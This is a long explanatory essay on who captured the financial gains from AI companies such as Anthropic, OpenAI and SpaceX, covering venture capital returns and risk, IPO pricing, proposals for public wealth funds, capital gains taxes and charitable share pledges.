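Larch returned 60 times the money invested in it, but the fund returned only 3.25 times. If that took ten years, the stake in Larch grew by 51% a year and the fund by 12.5%. Managers commonly keep a fifth of the profit, which would leave the fund's backers with $56 million, or 10.8% a year. The US stock market has returned an average of 10.1% a year over the past century, which would turn the fund's $20 million into about $52 million in ten years. Anyone who hears only about Larch will greatly overestimate what the fund's backers earned, an error called survivorship bias.

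The fund was also lucky to have a winner. If each start-up had a separate one-in-twenty chance of returning 60 times the money, about 36% of such funds would have no winner and would typically lose around three quarters of their money.

Real results are similarly lopsided. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined US start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. The economists had to estimate many missing sale prices, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

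They also obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm had given each company when they first invested. The scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns, so even these experienced investors could barely tell which companies would succeed. Google looked uncertain too, and some venture investors turned it down. Two firms each invested $12.5 million in it in 1999, and one of those stakes was worth more than $4 billion by 2005.

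Returns remain lopsided after companies list. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) covers 29,754 shares that traded in the United States between 1926 and 2025. The median share lost 6.9% over its time on the market, and 59% of companies left shareholders worse off than if they had held short-term government debt. Half of the $91 trillion that shareholders gained beyond the return on that debt came from 46 companies.

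A saver who picks a few shares will therefore probably miss the best ones, which a fund that holds the whole market always includes. Such a fund also gave savers a large gain from AI while Anthropic and OpenAI were private. Nvidia, whose chips train most leading models, accounted for about $4.5 trillion, or 9.3%, of the wealth that US shares created from 2017 to 2025. Anyone with a brokerage account could have bought its shares throughout that period.

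### Whether the reward exceeded the risk

Failures alone do not show that investors deserved a high return. The 3.25 multiple in the example already includes the 14 failures, and a fund that spreads its money widely can expect some winners to offset them. Finance theory holds that investors earn extra returns mainly for risk that spreading their money cannot remove, namely the risk that most of their holdings fall with the whole market.

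Economists measure that risk with beta. A fund with a beta of 1 tends to fall 10% when the market falls 10%, and a fund with a beta of 2 tends to fall 20%. An investor could get a similar effect by borrowing to buy more of an index fund, which would also raise returns in good years. Beating the stock market is therefore not enough to show that venture investors earned more than compensation for risk.

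US venture funds have beaten the stock market on average. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,408 US venture funds that began investing between 1984 and 2015. After fees, the average fund returned 1.29 times what its backers would have had from investing the same money in the S&P 500 on the same dates. Most groups of funds that started between 1999 and 2006 did worse than the index, and those that started in 2007 or later did better. Much of the value of the newest funds was still an estimate, because they had not yet sold most of their holdings.

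The advantage disappears once researchers allow for risk. *Risk-Adjusted Performance of Private Funds* (Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann, 2025) estimates the beta of North American venture funds at between 1.45 and 2.33, depending on the method. US venture funds earned about the same as equally risky holdings of listed shares, or less. An earlier review, *Risk Adjustment in Private Equity Returns* (Korteweg, 2019), concluded that the average fund had earned more than its risk justified before 2000 but not since. These studies, which count losers as well as winners, are the best evidence for the defenders' view.

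A venture fund's managers share in its early gains with the investors who supply its money. *Risk-Adjusting the Returns to Venture Capital* (Korteweg and Nagel, 2013) found that investments in start-ups earned well above what their risk justified, while venture funds earned about what it justified. Managers' fees probably explain part of the difference. If so, start-ups did pay more than the risk justified, and much of the excess went to fund managers rather than to the pension funds and universities that supplied the money.

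The evidence also largely predates the AI boom. Brown and colleagues used results up to the end of 2023 and left out funds that started after 2019. Venture funds have since done very well. *US PE/VC Benchmark Commentary*, by Slotsky and Carneal, reports a 21.1% return for 2025, though it adds that venture capital's longer record against the technology-heavy Nasdaq index is less consistent. Callan, an investment consultancy, found that venture capital had beaten comparable investments in US shares over the ten and twenty years to early 2026, but this comparison does not appear to adjust for venture capital's higher risk.

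### What a stake is worth to its founder

The argument from risk is more convincing for founders, who cannot spread their work over 20 companies. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) studied two decades of venture-backed founders and found that they received an average of $5.8 million each when their companies listed or were sold. But almost three quarters received nothing, and a few received more than a billion dollars. Founders also accepted lower salaries than they could have earned elsewhere.

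Hall and Woodward then calculated the guaranteed sum that a founder would accept at the start instead of this gamble. They assumed a common degree of risk aversion, under which an extra dollar matters a quarter as much to someone whose wealth has doubled. On that assumption, the gamble was worth barely more than a safe salaried job.

A simpler example shows how a gamble with an average payout in the millions can be worth little to someone with modest savings. An engineer with $200,000 in savings has a one-in-four chance of receiving $20 million and otherwise gets nothing. The average payout is $5 million, but an engineer as risk-averse as Hall and Woodward assumed would accept a guaranteed $66,000 instead. An equally risk-averse person who already had $100 million would want about $4.3 million for the same chance.

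Wealthy investors who spread their money across many investments need much less compensation for the same risk than a founder does, so the argument is a better defence of founders' gains than of their backers'. It also applies to early employees who took shares in place of salary and could not sell them.

The argument that early holders were paid for risk applies less well to some founders of frontier AI companies. Elon Musk was already rich when he founded SpaceX, and leading AI researchers whose company failed could expect well-paid offers elsewhere. People also start companies because they want to do the work, so some would have accepted the risk for a smaller reward. The risk also shrinks as a company grows. Investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round were buying into a company that already had billions of dollars in sales, so they cannot justify their gains by risk to the same extent as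 those who financed it before it had a product.

### Rationed access to the best companies

Competition among investors should limit their returns to fair pay for risk, because if a start-up's shares are too cheap, another investor will offer more. But founders do not always take the highest offer, so an investor they favour may get shares for less than others would pay.

*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) found that this advantage can begin with luck. Venture firms with one more IPO among their first ten investments had an IPO rate about 1.6 percentage points higher on later investments, fewer than one in five of which reached an IPO. Early success came largely from investing in the right industry and place at the right time, which firms could not do reliably. But success made them prestigious, and founders offered prestigious firms better deals.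 Other research cited in the paper found that founders accept lower valuations from such firms. According to IESE, the business school where Samila works, successful firms gained better access to second and third funding rounds in particular, when companies are less risky.

Good results tended to repeat. Harris and colleagues found that a firm's next venture fund returned 2.22 times what the S&P 500 would have if its previous fund had ended in the top quarter, and 0.75 times if it had ended in the bottom quarter. Backers have to decide whether to join the next fund before they know the previous one's final result, but ranking funds on their results up to that point still separated later funds that returned 1.81 times the index from those that returned 1.01 times. Korteweg, Panageas and Systla (2022) found that access also matters among the institutions that supply the money, with some US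 public pension plans doing better because they could get into more successful private funds.

Defenders can reply that a famous investor helps a start-up hire staff and win customers, so a lower share price is payment for that help. Nanda and colleagues found little evidence that differences in such help explained the repeated success, though founders may still believe in its value. The average fund's ordinary returns do not answer the objection either, because a small group of firms could still regularly earn more than their risk warrants.

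It is less clear that savers paid for this advantage. Suppose Larch sells a million shares to a prestigious fund for $10 each, although a less prestigious one offered $12. Larch has $2 million less to spend, which hurts its founders and staff, but savers who buy at the IPO years later still pay the market price. Savers lacked the chance to make their own offer. Although taking a risk can justify a reward, it cannot justify a law that kept most households from taking the same risk.

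### When a wrong price can last

The claim that later prices are fair rests on competition between traders. If Larch trades at $300 and careful investors conclude from public information that it is worth $350, their buying will push the price up, just as their selling would push it down if they thought it was worth $250. A saver who has never read Larch's accounts then pays a price set by people who have. Economists call this the efficient-market hypothesis. It allows for prices that turn out to be badly wrong, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from public information.

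Professional investors have some power to reject high prices, as OpenAI found in its latest funding round. After a listing, though, investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it only if they own it or can borrow it. In a short sale, a trader borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. The lender charges a fee and may demand the share back early. If the share doubles in price before it falls, the trader's loss at that point equals the price they sold it for, so a trader who is right about a company's value can still run out of money.

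A small float makes this worse. Suppose only 1.5 million of Larch's 12 million shares can trade. Optimists think a share is worth $400 and have $800 million to spend, while pessimists think it is worth $200.

- **No short selling.** Optimists can afford every available share at $400, so the price rises to about that level and the pessimists' opinion has no effect.
- **Some short selling.** Pessimists borrow 1 million shares and sell them. Optimists must now absorb 2.5 million shares, and their $800 million covers only $320 for each.
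- **The lock-up ends.** Without any short selling, early holders sell 3 million shares. Optimists could pay only about $178 each for all 4.5 million, so the price falls to $200, where pessimists start to buy.

Nobody learned anything new about Larch in any of these cases. The price changed because more shares became available.

In March 2000, a real share price was wrong for weeks for much the same reason. 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld computer business, in an IPO and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $140, but it closed at about $82. Traders could see the error, but they could not borrow enough Palm shares to correct it.

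SpaceX and Anthropic also listed with small floats, with IPOs covering about 5% and 6% of their shares respectively. That does not show that either was overpriced. Both offerings were huge, so short sellers may have found far more shares to borrow than they could for Palm. But a wrong price for Anthropic would be much harder to recognise, because no other share gives its owner a fixed number of Anthropic shares, as 3Com's did with Palm.

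A broad fund reduces a saver's loss from an overpriced company but does not prevent it. If the company makes up 2% of the fund and its shares fall by half, the fund loses 1% of its value. The saver has still paid too much for those shares, even if the fund's fees are low.

### Evidence that would count against the view

Better data on venture funds could weaken the claim that early holders were paid for risk. If funds started in the 2010s and early 2020s beat equally risky listed shares by a wide margin, after fees and including all the failures, their backers earned more than the risk justified. One boom might be luck, so the evidence would be stronger if the excess returns lasted through a later slump. It would also be hard to defend large gains as pay for risk if investors in the last rounds before a listing regularly made such gains and seldom lost money.

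The end of a lock-up is a useful test of whether later prices are fair, because investors know the date in advance. A fair price should already allow for the extra shares that can then be sold, so repeated falls around that date, across many companies, would suggest that prices had been too high. Years of poor returns on new listings, compared with similar companies that were already public, would suggest the same. A crash in Anthropic's shares alone would be weak evidence, since a fair price for a risky company has to allow for the chance of a crash.

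## The view that buying shares cannot spread the gains widely

Earlier access, a fairer IPO price and a cheap index fund all help people who have money to invest. Some critics are more concerned about people who have none. A family that spends all it earns could not have bought shares in Larch, the invented AI company, at $10 or at $300, so changing the rules on who may invest would not help it.

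These critics expect the problem to grow as AI improves. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", while people who work for a living fall behind or lose their jobs. A worker without shares would lose income and gain nothing from the companies responsible. Nobody knows whether AI will cut total pay, but rich households already own so much of the stock market that even a long boom adds little to most families' wealth.

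### Who owns shares now

Most American families own some shares, though usually not many. The Motley Fool reports that 58% held stock in 2022, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but only 21% owned shares in individual companies. It also cites Federal Reserve data for early 2026, when the richest 1% held 50% of shares and the richest 10% held 87%. The bottom half held 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

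The last column below divides a $1 trillion rise in share values among about 135 million US households, in proportion to the shares each group already holds.

| Households, by wealth | Share of equities and fund shares | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $370,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $30,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $2,200 |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $160 |

The Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately, so these figures understate what many middle-income families own. Even so, shares are much more concentrated than wealth overall. The top 1% held 31.7% of all US wealth in late 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in inequality mainly to three years of stock market gains. If share prices fell, the rich would lose the most in dollars, but other households would lose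 money too.

In South Korea, the early listing of companies that later profited from AI evidently did not settle who should benefit. The chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix listed decades ago, so anyone with savings could have bought their shares before AI pushed each company's value to around $1 trillion. Yet according to 鲍 in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, suggested a "citizen dividend" to share the excess profits from AI.

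### What a public fund would pay

A public wealth fund holds investments for a whole population and pays out some of their value. OpenAI proposed one in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a paper it described as "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments, but the paper left open where the fund's first assets would come from. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested that OpenAI and other leading AI companies each contribute 5% of their shares.

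If a fund held 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its IPO, its stake would be worth $75 billion. If it paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $3 billion, or about $11.50 for each of 260 million adults. Adding 5% of SpaceX at its IPO valuation and 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion would raise the payment to about $35. To pay every adult $1,000 a year, the fund would need $6.5 trillion in shares.

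Alaska's fund can pay much more because it has over $89 billion, mostly from oil money, for a population of under a million. It paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that Altman's 5% either relies on hype or falls far short of covering the damage AI might do. The second criticism is hard to dispute at today's valuations, since $35 a year would mean little to someone who had lost a job.

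Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger stake. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would hand over half its equity as a one-time tax. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would release $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for everyone in the country. Congress could also spend some of that money on health care, education and housing, which would leave less for direct payments.

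If half the companies' equity is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, about three times the combined value of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the fund would therefore have to come from other companies, including some whose shares savers have been able to buy for years.

The fund would also need cash for its payments, and because fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, it might have to sell shares every year. Raising the whole $350 billion that way would mean selling roughly four times as much stock, by value, as investors bought in Anthropic's IPO. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings each year, it would have only about 60% of its original shares after ten years, and payments would hold steady only if share prices rose by a little over 5% a year.

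According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, but some form of public stake has support in both parties and in the industry. President Trump told reporters in June that he was open to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported a survey in which 69% of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

### Whether the public buys its stake or receives it

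A public fund that bought shares now would be a late buyer. If the US government paid $75 billion for 5% of Anthropic, some of that money could go to early holders selling their shares. If it borrowed the money at 4%, the interest would cost $3 billion a year, as much as the fund's entire payout. Taxpayers would gain only if the shares returned more than the interest. If the share price halved, the stake would be worth $37.5 billion less than the government paid.

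Supporters reply that the public need not buy shares, because companies could donate them or the government could collect them as a tax. Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if AI companies lost value after the tax, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is only partly right, because although a fund that paid nothing for its shares cannot lose money it put in, its holdings would still fall in value and its payments would probably shrink.

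Shares that are free to the public still cost existing shareholders money. Say Larch has 12 million shares trading at $300 and a new law gives a public fund half the company. Larch could comply by issuing another 12 million shares to the fund. The company is worth no more than before, so each share is now worth $150. This tax on shares takes $150 a share from every existing shareholder, whatever they paid. A founder who paid one cent a share loses half of a gain of almost $300, while a saver who bought at the IPO for $300 loses half of the money they put in.

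Poorer households as a group would still gain from Sanders's plan. Even if US households directly owned every share it took, the bottom half, with 1.1% of those shares, would lose about $77 billion once and could receive about $175 billion every year if the fund paid everyone equally. Both figures assume that share prices would not fall, which is doubtful. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), a company that later issued new shares, even to pay its staff, would have to give the government half of them. Larch would have to issue 3 million shares to sell 1.5 million to investors, which would make raising money far more expensive.

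A stake announced before an IPO costs late buyers less than one announced afterwards. In October 2026, a month before it listed, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to its own fund. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), the finance professor Jay Ritter said the timing helped investors "know what they're buying". Buyers could allow for the commitment by offering slightly less for each share, and if they did, existing shareholders bore the cost.

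### When the government is a shareholder

Sanders wants the public to have power over AI companies as well as income from them. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Opponents think this would give the state too much power or the wrong incentives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to run AI policy at the White House, warned that government ownership could lead to mass surveillance through a social credit system.

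Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects on more practical grounds that a government with a large stake would have reason to make sure AI companies never failed. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but a later Congress could find the money elsewhere. The ban also would not stop politicians from treating companies leniently when those companies' profits paid for voters' yearly cheques. Non-voting shares would address Sacks's objection better than Kimball's, because the government would still want the share price to rise.

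The companies may welcome that incentive. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Donating a 5% stake could be cheap for a company if it persuaded the government to drop a costly rule.

Futurism objects that a public fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, and prefers proven programmes such as unemployment insurance. A fund could reduce this risk by investing in many industries, but it would then need far more money to give each person the same stake in AI.

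### Accounts for children and taxes on gains

A government can also give shares to individuals. Under the Trump Accounts scheme, the Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into low-cost funds that track US shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. If shares returned 10.1% a year, their average over the past century, $1,000 would grow to about $5,650 in 18 years, before inflation. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so children with richer parents will probably end up with much more.

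Some AI wealth may go into such accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to the scheme (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Elon Musk has promised one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" next year (The National, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*). At SpaceX's IPO price of $135, those shares would cost just under $10 billion, or a little over half a percent of the company. Neither gift would do much for adults who lose their jobs in the meantime.

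A tax on gains, unlike a tax on shares, would treat early holders and late buyers differently. The top federal rate on shares held for over a year is 23.8%, so a founder who sells a million Larch shares for $300 million owes about $71 million. A saver who bought at $300 and sells at $150 owes nothing on the sale. The government can spend the revenue on people with no savings, and it does not need to own AI companies or guess which will succeed. OpenAI's April paper also proposed higher taxes on capital gains at the top.

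This tax is weak because it normally falls due only when someone sells. A founder can keep the shares and borrow against them for living expenses, and under current law the gain is never subject to income tax if the founder still owns them at death. Congress could instead tax gains every year. Founders of private companies would then owe cash based on an estimated valuation, and the government would have to decide what to refund if the price later collapsed.

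### Shares promised to charity

US donors who give shares to charity usually avoid tax on the gain and can also claim a deduction, so the Treasury bears part of the cost. AI companies and their staff have promised to give away, or already hold in a foundation, some very large stakes:

| Stake | Approximate value | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic |
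| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | $66 billion | Mostly the staff, through charities and giving accounts |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | The seven founders |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $220 billion | The foundation's board |

The Anthropic figures use the IPO price of $83 and estimates collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). AI Coachella Valley (2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about 26% and values it using OpenAI's March funding round.

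Anthropic has placed 846.8 million shares in its fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the fund might give to traditional nonprofits or make "direct distributions to specific populations", which could include workers displaced by AI. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it has no duty to distribute at least 5% of its assets a year, as a private foundation normally must. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was closer to an intention for the future than "an act now".

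About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for this match in the third quarter of 2026, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss, according to *Anthropic's IPO is reportedly oversubscribed as founders sell $1.75bn* (Dina, 2026). The company pays the match in new non-voting shares, so it uses no cash but slightly shrinks the stake of every other shareholder, including savers who bought at the IPO.

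The founders have pledged 80% of their shares. Anthropic's registration statement calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could force a founder to honour one. The lock-up also prevents most staff from selling or donating most of their shares until spring 2027, and it covers some of the founders' shares until as late as November. Many donors will use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to working charities.

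The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake, but the $1 billion in grants it promised in 2026 is less than half a percent of the stake's estimated value. Much of the rest will be hard to spend while OpenAI is private, because the foundation would first have to find approved buyers for its shares.

If Anthropic, its founders and its staff kept all their promises to donate, they would give away about $248 billion at the IPO price. Split equally among American adults, that would be a one-time payment of about $950 each. The same money could do far more for each recipient in very poor countries, where the charity GiveDirectly sends cash to households. A fund for US citizens would pay nothing to people there. But the donors will choose the causes, which may include AI safety research and animal welfare, and a family without savings has no claim on any of the money.

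## How much of the gain came before ordinary savers could buy

An investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 had more than 300 times their money by the IPO in November 2026. Someone who bought at the IPO price had gained about 52% by 4 December. The difference is smaller in dollars per share, because the later rise started from a much higher price. About two thirds of the dollar gain so far came before the listing and one third in the two weeks after it.

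### Anthropic's share price from 2021 to the IPO

Anthropic replaced each of its shares with ten on 17 September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The $589.01 per share that investors paid in May is therefore equivalent to $58.90 after the split. Those investors were 41% ahead at the IPO price of $83, although they would seem to have lost most of their money if the May price were not adjusted. The valuations are consistent with a ten-for-one split, since they imply about 1.64 billion shares in May and 18 billion after the IPO.

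The table below divides Forge Global's prices by ten.

| Round | Price per share, after the split | Post-money valuation | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $0.26 | $623 million | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt |
| April 2022 | $1.12 | $4.0 billion | Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX |
| May 2023 | $1.12 | $4.6 billion | Google, Menlo Ventures, Salesforce |
| October 2023 | $3.00 | $14.6 billion | Google |
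| March 2024 | $3.00 | $18.4 billion | Amazon, Google |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed, Fidelity, General Catalyst |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $183 billion | Iconiq, Fidelity, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $380 billion | Coatue, Singapore's GIC, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Sequoia |
| IPO, November 2026 | $83.00 | About $1.5 trillion | Institutions and the public |

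Sources disagree on the date of the second round. Forge Global gives February 2023, but Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which draws on corporate filings, gives April 2022. The earlier date must be more accurate, because Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022.

The next table gives the return on each round. The yearly rate is the steady growth that would turn the round's price into $83 by the IPO, so 100% means doubling every year. The last column uses a closing price of about $126 on 4 December, calculated from two reports. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gave a price and percentage fall that morning which imply a previous close of about $121. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026) reported that the shares ended the day up 4.1%.

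| Round | Multiple at the IPO price | Yearly rate to the IPO | Multiple at the 4 December close |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 324 | 187% | 491 |
| April 2022 | 74 | 157% | 112 |
| May 2023 | 74 | 243% | 112 |
| October 2023 | 28 | 196% | 42 |
| March 2024 | 28 | 251% | 42 |
| March 2025 | 15 | 383% | 22 |
| September 2025 | 5.9 | 332% | 8.9 |
| February 2026 | 3.2 | Held under a year | 4.9 |
| May 2026 | 1.4 | Held under a year | 2.1 |
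| IPO | 1 | | 1.5 |

Anthropic's first investors made the largest multiple, but they also waited longest. Money grew fastest for those who invested in March 2025, when the company was already selling its models to businesses. This pattern fits poorly with the argument that early holders earned their gains by taking the greatest risk. If returns simply compensated investors for risk, money should have grown fastest for those who invested before there was a product. However, one company's history cannot refute a theory about average returns, particularly when the company was chosen because it succeeded.

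Anthropic's valuation rose about 2,400-fold between the first round and the IPO, while its share price rose 324-fold, because the company kept issuing new shares to investors and staff. Reports that compare the first-round and IPO valuations therefore exaggerate an early investor's gain about sevenfold.

Most of the dollar gain before the IPO also came late. The share price rose by $82.74 between the first round and the IPO, and $57 of that came after February 2026. By February, when the price was $25.91, a first-round investor already had about 100 times their money. The price then tripled, which added more than twice as many dollars per share as the earlier hundredfold rise.

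Some investors paid much less than a round's headline price. Forge Global lists 163 million of the shares in Anthropic's May 2026 round at $20.93 or $50.48 before the split, while other investors paid $589.01. Buyers of the cheaper shares paid $5.5 billion for stock worth $96 billion at the headline price. These shares probably came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, often at a price fixed in advance. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon held $42.2 billion of Anthropic's notes. With the cheaper shares included, the May round covered about 16% of the company. Dividing the $65 billion raised by the $965 billion valuation gives less than 7%, because that calculation assumes every buyer paid full price.

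### What existing holders paid on average

A prospectus usually contains a dilution table, which compares the average price existing shareholders paid with the price new investors are paying. The total Anthropic has raised allows a rough version of this comparison. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the registration statement as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the IPO. Forge Global puts the total at $118 billion.

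| | Shares | Money paid to Anthropic | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holders | About 16.7 billion | $118 billion to $141 billion | $7 to $8.50 |
| Buyers of new shares in the IPO and the sale to business partners | 1.4 billion | $117.6 billion | $83 |

The new investors supplied 45% to 50% of all the money Anthropic had raised and received about 8% of the shares. They paid roughly ten times the average price paid for existing shares.

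That ratio can mislead because it counts only cash. Founders and employees paid little or no cash for their shares, but many had worked for years at a company that might have failed. The ratio also doesn't show how recently most of the money was invested. The February and May 2026 rounds supplied $95 billion, so most of the cash from existing holders had been invested less than a year before the IPO. A typical dollar invested before the listing had earned a multiple much closer to the 3.2 of February's investors than to the 324 of the first round's.

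### How much savers could have bought

The multiple of 324 applies only to the money raised in the first round, about $125 million. If the law had reserved the whole round for the 135 million US households in equal parts, each would have invested 92 cents. That stake would have been worth about $300 at the IPO price.

Adding the next two rounds raises the investment to no more than $11.50 per household and its value at the IPO to about $1,080. Both figures are upper limits, because Notice.co calculates the amounts raised as if investors bought every share Anthropic had authorised for each round. No plausible reform would have given savers all the shares either. Anthropic's earliest rounds were too small for wider access to have made most families rich, which favours the view that buying shares cannot spread the gains from AI widely.

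The later private rounds are better evidence for the view that the public got access too late. Investors put $42 billion into Anthropic at or near the headline prices of September 2025 and February 2026. Their shares were worth about $169 billion at the IPO, a gain of $127 billion, or about $940 per US household. They earned it in nine to fourteen months from a company that already had billions of dollars in revenue. An ordinary saver with a few hundred dollars to invest could have borne that risk, and rounds of this size had room for many such savers.

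A few savers did take part through funds. According to Notice.co, fifteen Fidelity mutual funds and one ARK fund held 2.6 million pre-split Anthropic shares in the third quarter of 2024, worth about $79 million. If the funds kept them all, those shares would have been worth about $2.2 billion at the IPO price. The holding was less than half a percent of the company, spread across funds that mostly owned other things, so it cannot have made much difference to a typical investor in them. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested in the September 2025 round, which gave Canadian teachers an indirect interest, though a pension that promises fixed benefits does not pass every investment gain on to its members.

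### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $1.25 trillion in its current funding round, an eightfold increase in about two years.

To leave out new investors' money, the table divides each pre-money valuation by the post-money valuation of the round before:

| Period | Calculation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to early 2025 | $260 billion ÷ $157 billion | 1.66 |
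| Early 2025 to March 2026 | $730 billion ÷ $300 billion | 2.43 |
| March 2026 to the open round | $1,250 billion ÷ $852 billion | 1.47 |

These multiply to about 5.9 for existing owners, before allowing for shares issued to staff. The calculation is also approximate because, until OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its investors held rights to part of its future profits instead of ordinary stock.

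Forge Global gives a price of $687.69 a share for the March 2026 round. If the number of shares has changed little since then, the current round implies about $1,010 a share. How much of the gain OpenAI's public buyers will have missed depends on the price it sets in its own IPO, so the amount is not yet known.

SpaceX was private for much longer than Anthropic. Google and Fidelity invested $1 billion in January 2015 for just under 10% of the company, which valued it at a little over $10 billion. SpaceX priced its insider share sales at $185 in December 2024 and $421 a year later, or $37 and $84.20 when adjusted for its five-for-one split. At the IPO price of $135, the December 2024 buyers had 3.6 times their money and the December 2025 buyers had 1.6 times. Those who bought at the final private price of $105.32 had a gain of 28% at the IPO.

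Some of SpaceX's value as a public company came from xAI. Investors valued xAI at $24 billion in May 2024, and the February 2026 merger valued it at $250 billion. The return on an early xAI share was much smaller than that tenfold rise, because in between xAI raised large sums and acquired Musk's social network, X, partly by issuing new shares. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share in the merger, so its owner gained the same 28% as other SpaceX shareholders between the merger and the IPO.

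### The gains that savers already had

Anyone who owned shares in Amazon or Alphabet, Google's parent company, indirectly owned a little of Anthropic long before November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google held 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares, which slightly reduce both stakes. At the IPO price, the stakes were worth about $220 billion and $200 billion, together more than four times what all buyers in the IPO paid.

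Almost all of the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic came from gains. Nolan reports that Amazon invested about $8 billion from 2023 and another $5 billion in the spring of 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it recorded a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026. Google invested a larger share of its money at high prices, including about $10 billion at $83 a share alongside the IPO, so to that extent Alphabet's shareholders also bought late.

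Microsoft and Nvidia had smaller stakes in Anthropic. They committed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in late 2025, and Forge Global lists both among the buyers in the February 2026 round. If they invested the full amounts at that round's price, their stakes were worth about $16 billion and $32 billion at the IPO. Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI, which was about 27% after the October 2025 reorganisation but has since been diluted by new shares. If it now owns a fifth of OpenAI, that stake is worth $250 billion at the company's latest valuation.

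An S&P 500 fund holds all these companies. Suppose the 500 companies in the index are worth $65 trillion in total. A saver with $10,000 in the fund then has the following indirect holdings:

| Stake | Value of the stake | Part of a $10,000 holding |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic | $420 billion at the IPO price | $65 |
| Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, if it owns a fifth | $250 billion | $38 |
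| Total | $670 billion | $103 |

At the 4 December close, the Anthropic part would be about $97 instead of $65. These amounts would change in proportion to the index's total.

The estimate assumes that the share prices of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft reflect the full value of their stakes. They may reflect less, because the companies would owe tax on any profit from selling the stakes, and investors may doubt that such large holdings could be sold at the quoted price. But the table leaves out what these companies earn by selling computing power to AI developers, and the gain from Nvidia's own shares.

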